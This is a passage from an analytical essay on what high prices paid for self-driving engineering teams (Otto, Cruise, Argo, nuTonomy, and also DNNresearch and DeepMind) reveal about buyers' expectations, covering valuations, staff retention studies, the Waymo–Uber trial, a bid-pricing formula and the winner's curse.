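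### Cruise

Cruise came much closer to success. Its valuation rose with each funding round:

| Date | Main outside investor | Valuation of Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | SoftBank | $11.5 billion |
| October 2018 | Honda | $14.6 billion |
| May 2019 | T. Rowe Price, an investment manager | $19 billion |
| January 2021 | Microsoft | $30 billion |

General Motors paid $581 million at closing when it bought Cruise in 2016. In June 2022 Cruise began charging the public for driverless rides in San Francisco. Waymo was the only other company charging for driverless rides in the United States at the time. At its height Cruise operated in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix (Wessling 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*).

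On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped driving nationwide, and its co-founder and chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. According to AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024), Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash.

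General Motors' executives kept saying for more than a year that Cruise would soon be back on the streets (Mathews, 2024). In December 2024 the company announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Mary Barra, its chief executive, told analysts that robotaxis were "not GM's core business" (RetailWire, *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans*, 2024). Cruise's engineers joined the team that works on driver assistance.

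#### What Cruise cost

The annual reports of General Motors for 2022 and General Motors for 2025 give Cruise's operating losses:

| Year | Operating loss | Separate charges for share awards and restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $887 million | None |
| 2021 | $1,196 million | None |
| 2022 | $1,890 million | $1,057 million |
| 2023 | $2,695 million | $478 million |
| 2024 | $1,701 million | $1,107 million |
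| 2025 | $273 million | None |

The operating losses, which exclude the first four years, total $8.6 billion, or $11.3 billion with the separate charges. Outside shareholders bore part of this. General Motors itself invested more than $10 billion in Cruise, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), so its payment at closing was less than 6% of what it eventually invested.

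Cruise never made a profit, but its employees made money from their shares. Their share awards had originally depended partly on an event that would let them sell the shares, such as a stock market listing. Cruise dropped that condition in March 2022, and awards covering 31 million shares immediately became the employees' property. Between 2022 and 2024, General Motors bought shares from them for about $1.1 billion in cash, almost twice what it had paid for the whole company in 2016.

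### Was Cruise a bad purchase?

General Motors did not obviously overpay for Cruise, which it bought for $581 million and which investors valued at $11.5 billion two years later. After SoftBank's investment, General Motors still owned about 80% of Cruise, worth about $9 billion on paper. It had spent heavily on Cruise by then, but selling even a quarter of its stake at that price would probably have recovered all of that spending. On this view, the purchase was a good one, and General Motors' mistake was to keep investing for so long.

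General Motors may not have been able to sell much of Cruise at those prices. The $11.5 billion valuation rested partly on money that SoftBank might never have to pay. SoftBank had promised $2.25 billion, but $1.35 billion of that was due only when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. SoftBank never paid that part, and General Motors invested the $1.35 billion itself in 2022.

The investors of 2019 and 2021 also had protection that ordinary shareholders lacked. If Cruise was sold or closed, they were entitled to the value recorded for their shares in General Motors' accounts or a proportional share of the proceeds, whichever was higher. Investors will pay more for shares with that protection, so multiplying the price of one by the total number of shares overstates the company's value. General Motors also supplied $1.0 billion of the $2.7 billion that Cruise raised in 2021, so outsiders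 did not set that valuation alone.

One investor, SoftBank, left with a profit. In March 2022 General Motors bought SoftBank's shares in Cruise for $2.1 billion, about $900 million more than their value in General Motors' accounts. General Motors was apparently confident enough in Cruise to buy more of it when it might have been selling. In February 2025 it bought out the remaining outside shareholders for what it calls "an insignificant amount".

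Even if General Motors could have sold Cruise at a large gain, that would not show that its timeline was sound, because an optimistic buyer can pay a high price and still be wrong. SoftBank invested six months after General Motors told investors to expect robotaxis at scale in 2019, and may simply have accepted that date.

The valuations also kept rising after that date slipped. In July 2019 Cruise admitted that it would not open its service that year. Eighteen months later it still had no paying passengers, and investors valued it at $11 billion more than before the delay. They may have decided that the eventual market was larger or that Cruise had fewer serious rivals, but they can't have been rewarding it for meeting its schedule. An investor who didn't expect robotaxis until 2035 could still have made a large profit by buying Cruise in 2016 and selling it in 2021.

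### Argo AI

In July 2019 Volkswagen agreed to join Ford as an investor in Argo, contributing $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, which the companies valued at $1.6 billion. The deal valued Argo at more than $7 billion, and in 2020 Ford recorded a gain of about $3.5 billion on its stake. In 2021 Lyft took a small stake at a valuation of about $12 billion. Lyft contributed data and access to its passengers, so that figure is weaker evidence of Argo's worth than a cash investment would have been.

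Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022, before it had opened a driverless service to the public. Doug Field, Ford's technology chief, said building a robotaxi for a dense city was "harder than putting a man on the moon" (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*). AP reported in *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss* (2022) that Ford's executives saw no path to profit on fully autonomous vehicles.

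Ford reduced the value of its stake by $2.7 billion and wrote off about $500 million in cash. Volkswagen Group recorded a charge of €1.9 billion. Much of Ford's $2.7 billion cancelled the paper gain of 2020, so these charges are a poor measure of what Argo cost.

*Ford posts loss, takes sharp turn away from automated driving* (Lienert and White, 2022) contrasted Ford's exit with General Motors' growing investment in Cruise. Cruise lost another $4.4 billion in 2023 and 2024, excluding the separate charges. Ford's decision looks wise in hindsight, but leaving was easier for Ford than it would have been for General Motors, because Cruise was already charging for driverless rides, while Argo's paying passengers, Lyft customers in Miami, still rode with a safety driver.

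### nuTonomy

Delphi, by then called Aptiv, put nuTonomy's team into a joint venture with Hyundai in 2020. The partners valued the venture, later called Motional, at about $4 billion, and Aptiv owned half. In 2024 Aptiv decided to stop funding it and sold part of its stake to Hyundai for roughly $450 million, about the headline price of nuTonomy. Aptiv had also been covering half of Motional's losses, so it probably didn't make money overall, but it did turn part of a highly valued stake into cash.

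### Waymo

Google valued its self-driving project, which became Waymo, at $4.5 billion at the end of 2015. Waymo took its first outside investment in March 2020. Komo's *How much has Waymo raised?* puts the round at $2.25 billion, and the reported valuation was just over $30 billion. Investors valued Cruise at about the same amount in January 2021, but four years later it was worth almost nothing.

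Waymo's valuation rose to more than $45 billion in October 2024 and to $126 billion in its latest round, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) had earlier reported that Alphabet would supply $13 billion of the $16 billion raised, which would leave about $3 billion from outsiders. New investors led the round, so the price is somewhat independent of Alphabet, but nobody has tested whether outsiders would buy a large part of Waymo at that price.

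Waymo's valuation is 28 times Google's estimate for 2015, but Google's return is smaller than that because the valuation includes about $27 billion that Waymo has raised since 2020, much of it from Alphabet. Waymo has also yet to earn the profits that would justify the valuation.

### Did the engineers stay?

A company that buys a start-up for its staff loses much of what it paid for if they leave, and acquired employees leave more often than other recruits. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US Census Bureau records to identify 3,700 high-tech start-ups, all less than ten years old, that other companies had bought between 1990 and 2011. He compared 230,000 of the start-ups' workers with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers had hired in the ordinary way in the same year, matching them by earnings, age and gender.

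In the first year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. The gap narrowed later, and over three years the acquired workers were about 15% more likely to leave. The difference was larger among high earners, whom a buyer presumably most wants to keep.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary recruits choose their employer, while most start-up employees have no say in who buys the company. Because the data don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, he left out people who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters and checked whether the acquired workers who left were more likely to become unemployed. They were not, which suggests that mass dismissals don't account for the difference.

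Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached a similar result with different data. They used more than 30 million résumés to follow the staff of venture-backed start-ups, and matched each acquired employee with a similar recruit who joined the same buyer in the same year. Acquired staff left at a much higher rate, and the difference was larger for people in senior jobs or with advanced degrees. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart suggests that people who chose a start-up may not suit a large company, and that the sale may give them enough money to leave.

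#### Otto and Cruise compared

If Otto's roughly 90 employees had left Uber at the 34% first-year rate Kim found for acquired workers, about 31 would have gone in the first year, compared with about 11 of 90 ordinary recruits. Nobody has published a full count for Otto. All four co-founders were gone within 20 months of the purchase, but their departures aren't directly comparable with Kim's rate, because he excluded founders from his main analysis and Uber fired one of the four.

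Contingent pay limited how much money Uber lost, because the team missed its performance goals, according to Gardner Business Media's *Last Co-Founder of Otto Robotic-Truck Unit Leaves Uber*. But Uber had bought Otto to save time, and it could not recover lost time by withholding shares.

General Motors kept Cruise's founders far longer. Vogt and his co-founder Daniel Kan stayed until November 2023, seven and a half years after the purchase, and Cruise remained a separate company in San Francisco. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024) finds that acquired workers are less likely to leave when the founders remain and the buyer doesn't absorb the start-up. Cruise had both advantages and got much further than Otto, but it still failed, so keeping the team can't have been enough.

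### How well did high bids predict success?

| Buyer and team | Price | Peak valuation | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Otto | $680 million headline price, mostly unpaid by 2018 | $7.25 billion in 2019, for Uber's whole self-driving unit | Uber transferred the unit to Aurora in 2020 |
| General Motors, Cruise | $1 billion headline price, $581 million at closing | $30 billion in 2021 | General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 |
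| Ford, Argo AI | Commitment of up to $1 billion | About $12 billion in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022 |
| Delphi, nuTonomy | $450 million headline price, $400 million at closing | About $4 billion in 2020, as part of Motional | Delphi's successor stopped funding Motional in 2024 |
| Google, Waymo | No comparable purchase; $1.1 billion spent by the end of 2015 | $126 billion in 2026 | Waymo runs driverless services in about 15 cities |

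High bids were a poor predictor of success. None of the four companies that bought or funded a team in these years still funds that team to build robotaxis, and several of them were recruiting from the company that now leads the field. Amazon waited and did better than any of them. It bought Zoox in 2020 for a reported $1.2 billion, less than half its 2018 valuation, and Zoox now carries passengers in Las Vegas.

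Five or six companies are too few to show that high bids cause failure, and Google itself paid one engineer more than $120 million. Among the four buyers, General Motors guaranteed the most money at closing and also got the furthest. Google differs from the others more clearly in that it started in 2009 and kept paying for 17 years. In 2016 an outsider could have known that Google had started early, but not how long each company would tolerate losses.

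## What can a high price for an engineer reveal about the buyer's beliefs?

When Waymo's case against Uber reached a jury in February 2018, both companies had the contracts for the Otto purchase and sworn testimony from the people who had negotiated it. They still disagreed about what Uber had paid for. Waymo said the price was so high because Uber was buying stolen trade secrets, and Uber said it was buying talent.

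Waymo based its argument on how little Otto had to sell. In court filings, it called the headline price a "remarkable sum" for "a company with few assets and no marketable product", IEEE Spectrum reported. Waymo's lawyer, Charles Verhoeven, told the jury that Uber had valued Levandowski and his colleagues at $592 million although "they hadn't created anything yet", according to Courthouse News.

Waymo (2017) had also drafted questions for Levandowski, though it expected him to refuse to answer most of them. According to the questions, he signed a term sheet with Uber on 22 February 2016, less than a month after he left Google, and an acquisition agreement on 11 April, when his company, Otto, was less than three months old. Waymo planned to ask him, "Uber could have just hired you, right?", implying that Otto had no honest reason to exist.

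Uber replied in August 2017 that it had "purchased talent, not technology", and had paid in incentive stock instead of cash. On the first day of the trial, Courthouse News reported, Uber's lawyer Bill Carmody called talent "the lifeblood" of Google's project. Cameron Poetzscher, Uber's head of corporate development, testified that Uber first considered becoming Levandowski's customer, then decided "we'd rather have these people as employees".

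The Los Angeles Times' *Theft, trade secrets, a strange request for a private room* (2018) described the price as the best illustration of the stakes and of the technology's value. Fortune had said in 2016 that the deal was "about talent and revenge".

Otto's lack of a product is weak evidence for Waymo's inference, because a company making an acqui-hire pays for work the staff haven't done yet. But Uber can't fully separate talent from technology either, since part of an engineer's value is what he learned from his last employer. Bratic quotes John Bares, who ran Uber's Pittsburgh team, as saying he had hoped for "filtered" advice from Levandowski about "which way to attack the mountain". That kind of know-how falls somewhere between a general skill and a confidential file, and any rival would have paid for it.

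Judge Alsup faced the same difficulty before the trial, when he excluded the opinions of Waymo's damages expert, Michael Wagner. Uber had paid $8 million in cash, plus 2.75% of Ottomotto's shares, for Tyto, the lidar company that Levandowski allegedly owned in secret. Wagner attributed the whole $8 million to a single trade secret. Alsup called this "absurd", because the purchase had also brought Uber five employees, some equipment and other intellectual property. He noted that the profits expected from Otto also came partly from an experienced team and the chance to slow down competitors. The companies settled four days after opening statements, so the jury never reached a verdict.

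Anyone who tries to infer a timeline from a price is in Wagner's position, with one number and several possible explanations for it.

### The most a buyer should pay

A simple formula separates the beliefs that go into a bid:

B = Δp × V × e^(−rT)

- B is the most the buyer should pay for the team.
- Δp is the amount by which the team raises the buyer's chance of success.
- V is the prize, meaning the value of success on the day the technology arrives, including any losses the buyer avoids by beating a rival.
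- r is the discount rate, the yearly return the buyer wants in exchange for waiting.
- T is the number of years until the technology arrives.

General Motors paid $581 million for Cruise at closing. Suppose it valued success at $100 billion and used a discount rate of 10%. (Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in 2026, so $100 billion is a reasonable figure for the eventual leader.) If General Motors expected robotaxis in four years, the payment made sense as long as Cruise raised its chance of success by about 0.9 percentage points:

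$581 million ÷ ($100 billion × e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.9%

If it expected to wait 12 years, Cruise had to add about 1.9 points:

$581 million ÷ ($100 billion × e^(−1.2)) ≈ 1.9%

An outsider couldn't tell a four-year timeline from a 12-year one without knowing whether General Motors thought Cruise improved its chances by one percentage point or two, and General Motors probably didn't know that itself.

The next table shows how many percentage points Cruise had to add under other assumptions, still with a discount rate of 10%.

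| Prize | Arrival in 4 years | Arrival in 12 years | Arrival in 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 8.7 | 19 | 86 |
| $100 billion | 0.9 | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| $1 trillion | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.9 |

The price alone doesn't reveal how large a prize the buyer expected or how soon, because a larger, later prize can justify the same payment as a smaller, earlier one. At a 10% discount rate, a tenfold larger prize makes up for about 23 years of delay, because e^(−0.1 × 23) is about one tenth. A prize of $1 trillion in 27 years therefore justifies the same payment as a prize of $100 billion in four. Published estimates of the market at the time differed by a factor of more than 100, so two buyers could easily have had prizes in mind that differed by a factor of ten.

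The date matters more if the buyer is impatient. Nina Qi, the Uber analyst who estimated what a one- or two-year lead would be worth, used a discount rate of 15%, which Bratic called unreasonable. At 30%, a return an investor might want from a very risky start-up, a prize ten times larger makes up for less than eight years of extra waiting. General Motors would then have needed Cruise to add about 21 points to justify a 12-year wait for $100 billion, which is a lot to expect from 40 people. An outsider who knew that a buyer used such a high rate could learn something about its timeline from the price. But companies seldom publish their rates, and a large carmaker can usually wait longer than a start-up investor.

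The formula also treats Δp and T as independent, but they probably aren't. Acquired staff tend to leave quickly, so a company that expects to wait 12 years should doubt that the engineers it buys today will still be there at the end. That would make a high price better evidence of an early date than the table suggests.

A high price may instead suggest that the buyer doesn't expect to launch soon. A company that believes it is six months from launching a service gains little from a new team, which would need most of that time to learn the existing system. Uber went looking for help in 2016 because it was behind. A team may be worth most to a buyer that expects a few more years of hard work, and less to one that expects to finish much sooner or much later.

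### Toyota and Uber

Toyota and Uber both left records of what they expected, so their spending can be compared with their beliefs. Toyota committed $1 billion to a research institute whose director said full autonomy was many years away. Uber offered a headline price of $680 million for Otto when its engineers were aiming to remove the safety driver by 2020. Ranking the two companies' optimism by their spending would wrongly put Toyota first.

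Toyota's spending was consistent with expecting robotaxis much later than Uber did. With a prize of $100 billion, a 10% discount rate and robotaxis four years away, the formula implies that Otto had to raise Uber's chance of winning by about one percentage point to justify the $680 million price. If Toyota expected to wait 12 years, its institute had to raise Toyota's chance by 3.3 points to justify $1 billion. Toyota was also setting up a laboratory of 200 people, more than twice the size of Otto, and it had a business selling roughly ten million vehicles a year to protect.

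The comparison is rough because Toyota's money was for five years of research, including robotics, and Uber guaranteed very little of Otto's price. If only half of Toyota's budget was for self-driving cars, the institute had to add 1.7 points instead of 3.3. But counting only what Uber guaranteed would make Toyota look even more optimistic by comparison, so the corrections don't fix the ranking.

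Uber's view of the stakes is much better documented than its timeline for self-driving cars. Kalanick said a rival with robotaxis could put Uber out of business. The two sides at the trial agreed on this, but on little else about Uber's motives. Verhoeven, who was trying to prove that Uber had cheated, told the jury that Uber saw Google's technology as an existential threat and needed to catch up fast, the Los Angeles Times reported.

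There is also no sign that anyone at Uber calculated the price from a date. Qi's estimates came closest, but when Waymo's lawyers asked whether she had considered the time saved when valuing the deal, she testified that her analysis "wasn't shared or used in really determining value". Bares testified that he had already stopped expecting the purchase to speed up Uber's work when Levandowski signed the term sheet on 22 February, and Uber went ahead anyway. All this testimony came from Uber's side and suited its case. The main alternative is that Uber priced the deal from a slide marked as highly speculative in its own analysts' model, but that would not make the price a much better forecast.

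A price reflects what the buyer believed when the terms were set, which may be long before the price becomes public. Newspapers reported the price of Uber's acquisition in August 2016, four months after the agreement, and readers naturally took it as a sign of what Uber believed in August. The gap was longer for Google's bonuses, which were paid in 2015 under terms from about 2011.

### Scarcity, rivals and expensive shares

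The formula gives the most a buyer should pay, and a sensible buyer tries to pay less. How much less depends on who else is bidding. If one company values a team at $1 billion and the next-highest bidder values it at $300 million, the first company can win with an offer slightly above $300 million. If another rival then joins the bidding and values the team at $900 million, the price triples, although the winner's opinion of robotaxis hasn't changed. In a contest like this, the price is better evidence of the runner-up's beliefs than of the winner's.

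A shortage of sellers has a similar effect. Fortune explained Otto's price partly by the small number of engineers with experience of self-driving cars, many of whom Uber had already hired from Carnegie Mellon. If ten teams as good as Otto had been for sale, Uber could have made them compete and would have paid less, even if it expected self-driving cars to arrive just as soon.

For *Was Uber's Deal With Otto Out of the Ordinary?*, Williams-Alvarez (2017) asked lawyers uninvolved in the case about the deal's terms. One of them, Jon Klassen, thought Otto had a good amount of bargaining power and said that buying an assembled team will probably cost more than hiring its members one by one. Kalanick had testified that the arrangement let Uber bring in people who were used to working together and could "build and innovate faster". Part of Otto's price may therefore have been a premium for a ready-made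 team, which Uber could have paid at any stage of the technology's development.

Another lawyer, David Gurnick, pointed to Uber's promise to cover certain legal claims arising from misconduct before the deal. He said that a seller normally protects the buyer against trouble from before the sale, but here the buyer was protecting the seller. Qi testified that she had never worked on a deal with such a provision. Uber must have wanted this team badly to accept that risk, but its reason may have been that Google was far ahead, regardless of when Uber expected self-driving cars to be ready.

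Hiring from a competitor also hurts the competitor. Alsup counted this among the legitimate benefits of the Otto purchase, and even Wagner accepted that Uber gained from leaving Google with fewer engineers, apart from any trade secrets. A company might pay for that benefit even if it had little use for the engineers itself.

The form of payment also matters. Uber promised about 12 million of its own shares for Otto, which were worth $566 million at Uber's 2016 valuation and $396 million at the $33 a share that SoftBank later proposed to pay. That $170 million drop could have happened without anyone changing their mind about self-driving cars.

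Shleifer and Vishny (2003), in *Stock Market Driven Acquisitions*, argue that managers who think their company's shares are overpriced have good reason to spend them on other companies before the price falls. Uber's managers may not have thought this in 2016, but if a company's shares are worth only two-thirds of their official value, a promise of $566 million in shares costs its owners about $377 million. High prices for engineers are therefore likely when technology shares are expensive, and investors may be paying a lot for those shares because of the same optimistic forecasts that an outsider hopes to check.

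### The winner's curse

A high bid can also be a mistake, and bidding contests tend to select mistakes. Imagine five companies that each estimate what a team is worth. Their estimates are right on average, but each has a standard error (a typical miss) of $300 million. The highest of five such estimates exceeds the truth by about 1.16 standard errors on average:

1.16 × $300 million ≈ $350 million

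If the team is really worth $500 million, the highest of the five bidders' estimates will average $850 million, even if no bidder has been careless or biased. Economists call this the winner's curse because the company that overestimates most is the most likely to win. The problem gets worse with more competition, as the highest estimate exceeds the team's real value by an average of about $170 million with two bidders and about $460 million with ten.

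A bidder who understands the problem can offer less than its own estimate. The evidence on whether bidders do this is mixed. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first described the winner's curse in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), after noticing that oil companies had earned surprisingly poor returns on leases in the Gulf of Mexico. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (1983), Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess of a jar's value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

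Experienced companies seem to handle the winner's curse better than students do. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) compared bids for American offshore oil leases between 1954 and 1970 with the leases' eventual value, and found that the companies knew about the curse and mostly allowed for it.

Oil companies, though, bid for leases repeatedly and soon learned from drilling whether they had paid too much. The buyers of self-driving teams had much less practice and had to wait years to find out. Kalanick testified that Uber hadn't made many acquisitions, according to Williams-Alvarez. Uber's position was probably closer to that of the students.

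The winner's curse is strongest when the object is worth the same to every bidder, like a jar of coins. Cruise was presumably worth more to a company that could build cars for it, and Otto was worth more to Uber than to a company that robotaxis didn't threaten. If the winner has the best use for a team, a high bid isn't necessarily a mistake. A private sale may also have had only one serious bidder, in which case no competition selected the buyer who overestimated the most.

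The same selection can distort timelines. If five companies' forecasts of the arrival date were right on average, with a standard error of four years, the earliest forecast would on average be more than four and a half years too early. The company that made it would also have the most reason to bid high, other things being equal. An outsider who studied only the winning bid would therefore see only the least reliable of the five forecasts.

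### Overconfident buyers

Richard Roll's *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (1986) explains how a buyer can overpay even without rival bidders. Roll asked readers to suppose that takeovers create no value, so a target company is worth exactly its market price. Managers considering a purchase will sometimes underestimate the target's value and sometimes overestimate it. They quietly drop the idea if their estimate is below the market price and bid if it is above, so every bid the public sees is based on an overestimate. Roll suggested that many managers are too sure of themselves to realise this and distrust their own figures.

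If Roll was right, the owners of target companies should gain from takeovers, the owners of buyers should lose, and the gains and losses should roughly cancel out. The studies he reviewed found clear gains for targets but small and inconsistent results for buyers. He concluded that hubris could explain the evidence, but he could not rule out that some takeovers create value.

Later researchers tried to measure the managers' confidence directly. Hayward and Hambrick (1997), in *Explaining the Premiums Paid for Large Acquisitions*, studied 106 deals and found that chief executives paid more when their companies had recently done well, when the press had praised them, and when they earned far more than their deputies. Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, classed chief executives as overconfident if they kept options on their own company's shares much longer than was prudent.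 These executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition than others did. Investors were also more sceptical of their deals. The buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.9% when the deal was announced, compared with 0.12% for other buyers.

These studies mostly cover large companies buying other companies that had a market price, which Otto and Cruise didn't. Their findings may still apply, because here too, as in Roll's argument, the buyers with low valuations go unseen. A carmaker that looked at a self-driving start-up in 2016 and decided it was worth less than the founders wanted would have walked away without any price becoming public, while newspapers reported on the companies that went ahead.

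It is harder to say whether hubris explains any particular deal. Uber had two of the features that Hayward and Hambrick associate with high premiums, very fast growth and heavy press coverage, but so did other successful companies that bought nothing. General Motors did not obviously overpay for Cruise, since investors valued it at many times the purchase price two years later, though those investors may have been overconfident too.

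### What contract terms can reveal about dates

If the amount is ambiguous, the terms of the deal might be clearer, because some of them mention dates. Waymo planned to ask Levandowski whether he and the other founders would receive up to $680 million if they reached their targets "on the dates specified". Such a deadline is weaker evidence of the buyer's expected timeline than it seems, even apart from Kalanick's testimony that the team could miss the deadlines and still collect everything.

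When the team misses a deadline, the buyer keeps money that would have gone to the seller. A buyer who gives the team a 25% chance of earning $592 million expects to pay $148 million, while one who puts the chance at 75% expects to pay $444 million. If both buyers were willing to pay $148 million on average, the doubtful one could promise $592 million and the confident one only about $197 million. A very large headline price made up of contingent pay may therefore come from a buyer who seriously doubts the team will succeed.

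The sellers would have to be more hopeful than the buyer to accept pay that depends on milestones instead of guaranteed money. So Otto's contract is better evidence that Levandowski expected to succeed than that Uber expected him to. He was one of the best-paid engineers in the industry, so he had a good alternative, yet he accepted those terms. Bratic, citing two witnesses from Uber's side, noted in September 2017 that the team had reached none of the milestones. By then Levandowski had lost his shares.

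A deadline is better evidence of a buyer's beliefs when the buyer loses money if the work is late. An order for cars that a company must accept and pay for by 2021, whether or not the software is ready, would be much better evidence than a bonus that lapses in 2021. So would an expensive lease on depots. Engineers' contracts rarely include such commitments. The nearest equivalent is guaranteed pay that ends on a fixed date, after which the staff are free to leave.

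In principle, a short vesting period suggests that a company expects to finish early. If it expects a project to take 12 years but lets its engineers' shares vest in four, it will have to pay them again to hold them for the last eight. In practice, four years is the usual period in Silicon Valley for all kinds of work, including work with no finishing date, so an outsider can learn something only from an unusual choice. The length of General Motors' agreements to keep key people at Cruise might have been informative, but the company didn't publish it in its annual report.

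The choice between cash and shares provides a different kind of evidence. A buyer that pays cash at closing bears the whole risk of being wrong, so Delphi's $400 million upfront payment for nuTonomy is firm evidence that Delphi thought the company was worth at least that much. It doesn't show when Delphi expected a return. The only part of the deal tied to a date was about $50 million, roughly 11% of the total, which depended on milestones within three years. When a buyer pays in its own shares, the sellers take on part of the risk, and they must also have some confidence in the buyer's other business. Otto's engineers could have accepted Uber shares because they liked Uber's prospects with human drivers.

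Some recent contracts are more useful to an outsider trying to infer the buyer's beliefs. Quartz (2026) reports that Uber has committed nearly $500 million to Nuro, the start-up supplying the self-driving system for Uber's robotaxi programme, and that Nuro receives part of the money only as it passes milestones in driverless testing and in carrying passengers. Those milestones are a much better measure of progress towards a real service than detecting a pedestrian in a black jacket was. They would be good evidence that Uber wants to reach the public and not just stage a demonstration. To infer when Uber expects that to happen, an outsider would also need to know the deadlines and who loses money if Nuro is late.

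SoftBank's promise of a further $1.35 billion once Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use shows how conditional payments can mislead. SoftBank would owe none of that money if the cars were never ready, yet an observer could easily have taken the promise as a sign that they soon would be.

### Paying as evidence

There is still a good argument for taking pay seriously. Economists generally give more weight to costly actions than to free statements, because a company that didn't believe in a technology would be unlikely to spend heavily on it. An executive who tells a conference that driverless cars will arrive by 2021 loses nothing if they don't, while a company that spends $581 million can't get the money back by changing its mind.

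A large guaranteed payment does rule out some combinations of beliefs. With a prize of $100 billion and a 10% discount rate, a buyer that expected to wait 50 years would have needed Cruise to raise its chance of success by 86 percentage points to justify the price. That is an implausible thing to believe about a 40-person start-up with no product on the market. So the payment is decent evidence that General Motors thought robotaxis were possible and less than 50 years away, unless it had a much larger prize in mind or was buying Cruise for some other use.

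It is much weaker evidence for choosing between four years and 12. Imagine an outsider in 2016 who thought each equally likely to be General Motors' true expectation. Suppose also that 30% of companies with the shorter timeline would have made such a purchase, and 20% of those with the longer one, since scarcity and fear of rivals would affect both. After seeing the purchase, the outsider should put the chance of the shorter timeline at:

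0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20) = 60%

The percentages are invented, but the purchase can move the estimate far from 50% only if companies with long timelines rarely pay such prices. Toyota's $1 billion institute suggests that some do. The 60% is also only the chance that General Motors believed robotaxis were four years away. The chance that they really were could be lower, because the highest bidders are more likely than other companies to have been too optimistic.

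Contingent pay is even weaker evidence of a buyer's beliefs, since a buyer who doubts the project will succeed expects to pay little of what it promises. The 2016 deals were therefore not equally good evidence, although press reports put their headline prices side by side. General Motors' closing payment did not depend on later results, but most of what Uber promised for Otto did. For an outsider, the leaked figures on how often Uber's safety drivers took over were a far better reason to doubt the 2020 target than the $680 million price for Otto was to believe it.

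## Have other hiring booms predicted what followed?

To judge how much weight extreme pay deserves as a forecast, an outsider would need to know how often it came before success and how often before disappointment. One episode can't show that. The other cases should be booms in which pay was extreme, however they ended, because choosing only famous failures or famous successes would bias the comparison.

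Google's purchases of two AI start-ups, DNNresearch in 2013 and DeepMind in 2014, clearly qualify. The internet boom of the late 1990s and the virtual-reality boom around 2021 are weaker cases because, although companies hired or spent heavily, it is harder to show that they paid ordinary engineers extraordinary amounts.

| Episode | Price or pay | Expectation | Date | Size | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
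| DNNresearch | $44 million for three people | Better speech, image and language software | Product within months | Very large | Google fell behind, then recovered |
| DeepMind | $400 million to $650 million for 50 to 75 people | AGI, with no date | Early success at Go; AGI had no deadline | Very large | Google fell behind, then recovered |
| Internet boom | Starting pay 5% above other sectors in France | Rapid growth of internet businesses | Too early for many investors | Large in the end | Many employers failed |
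| Virtual reality | No reliable price per head | A billion users within a decade | Due in 2031 | Far smaller so far | Undecided |

### DNNresearch

In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a neural network (software that learns from examples) that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), the Chinese internet company Baidu then offered the three men $12 million. Hinton realised they had no idea what they were worth, so they decided to auction themselves.

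Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, returned at $37 million and left again. The sellers stopped the auction at $44 million, while the bids were still rising, because they wanted to work for Google.

The price had almost quadrupled since Baidu's first offer, though the research hadn't changed. Most of the increase came from competition. The most eager bidder would have paid even more, but the sellers cared about more than money. The final price works out to $14.7 million a person, almost exactly what General Motors paid per person for Cruise at closing.

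The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) named speech recognition, computer vision and language understanding as the likely uses. According to Rosenberg's *Improving Photo Search* (2013), Google built models similar to the Toronto team's and found that they had twice the average precision of other methods it had tried. Google acquired the rights to the technology and was using it to search users' photos little more than six months after work began.

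Google could therefore test the technology on its own photos, whereas no buyer of a self-driving team could test a finished robotaxi. Google could also launch its photo search while it still sometimes mistook a donkey for a dog, because such mistakes might annoy users but wouldn't injure anyone.

### DeepMind

The hopes for DeepMind were much larger and vaguer. Its founders wanted to build AGI, and Larry Page became interested after seeing its software play old Atari games. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) described more modest aims for the field, such as recognising faces in video or words in speech. A reader could have inferred either expectation from DeepMind's price.

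Reports differ on how much Google paid for DeepMind. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quotes a story from the technology site Re/code that put the price at $400 million and called the deal largely a purchase of talent. Metz and colleagues later gave $650 million. Business Insider put the staff at between 50 and 75, so the price per head was between $5.3 million and $13 million. MIT Technology Review asked how much "a dozen deep-learning researchers" were worth. Dividing $400 million among twelve people gives more than $33 million each, but the figure is that high only because it leaves out most of the staff.

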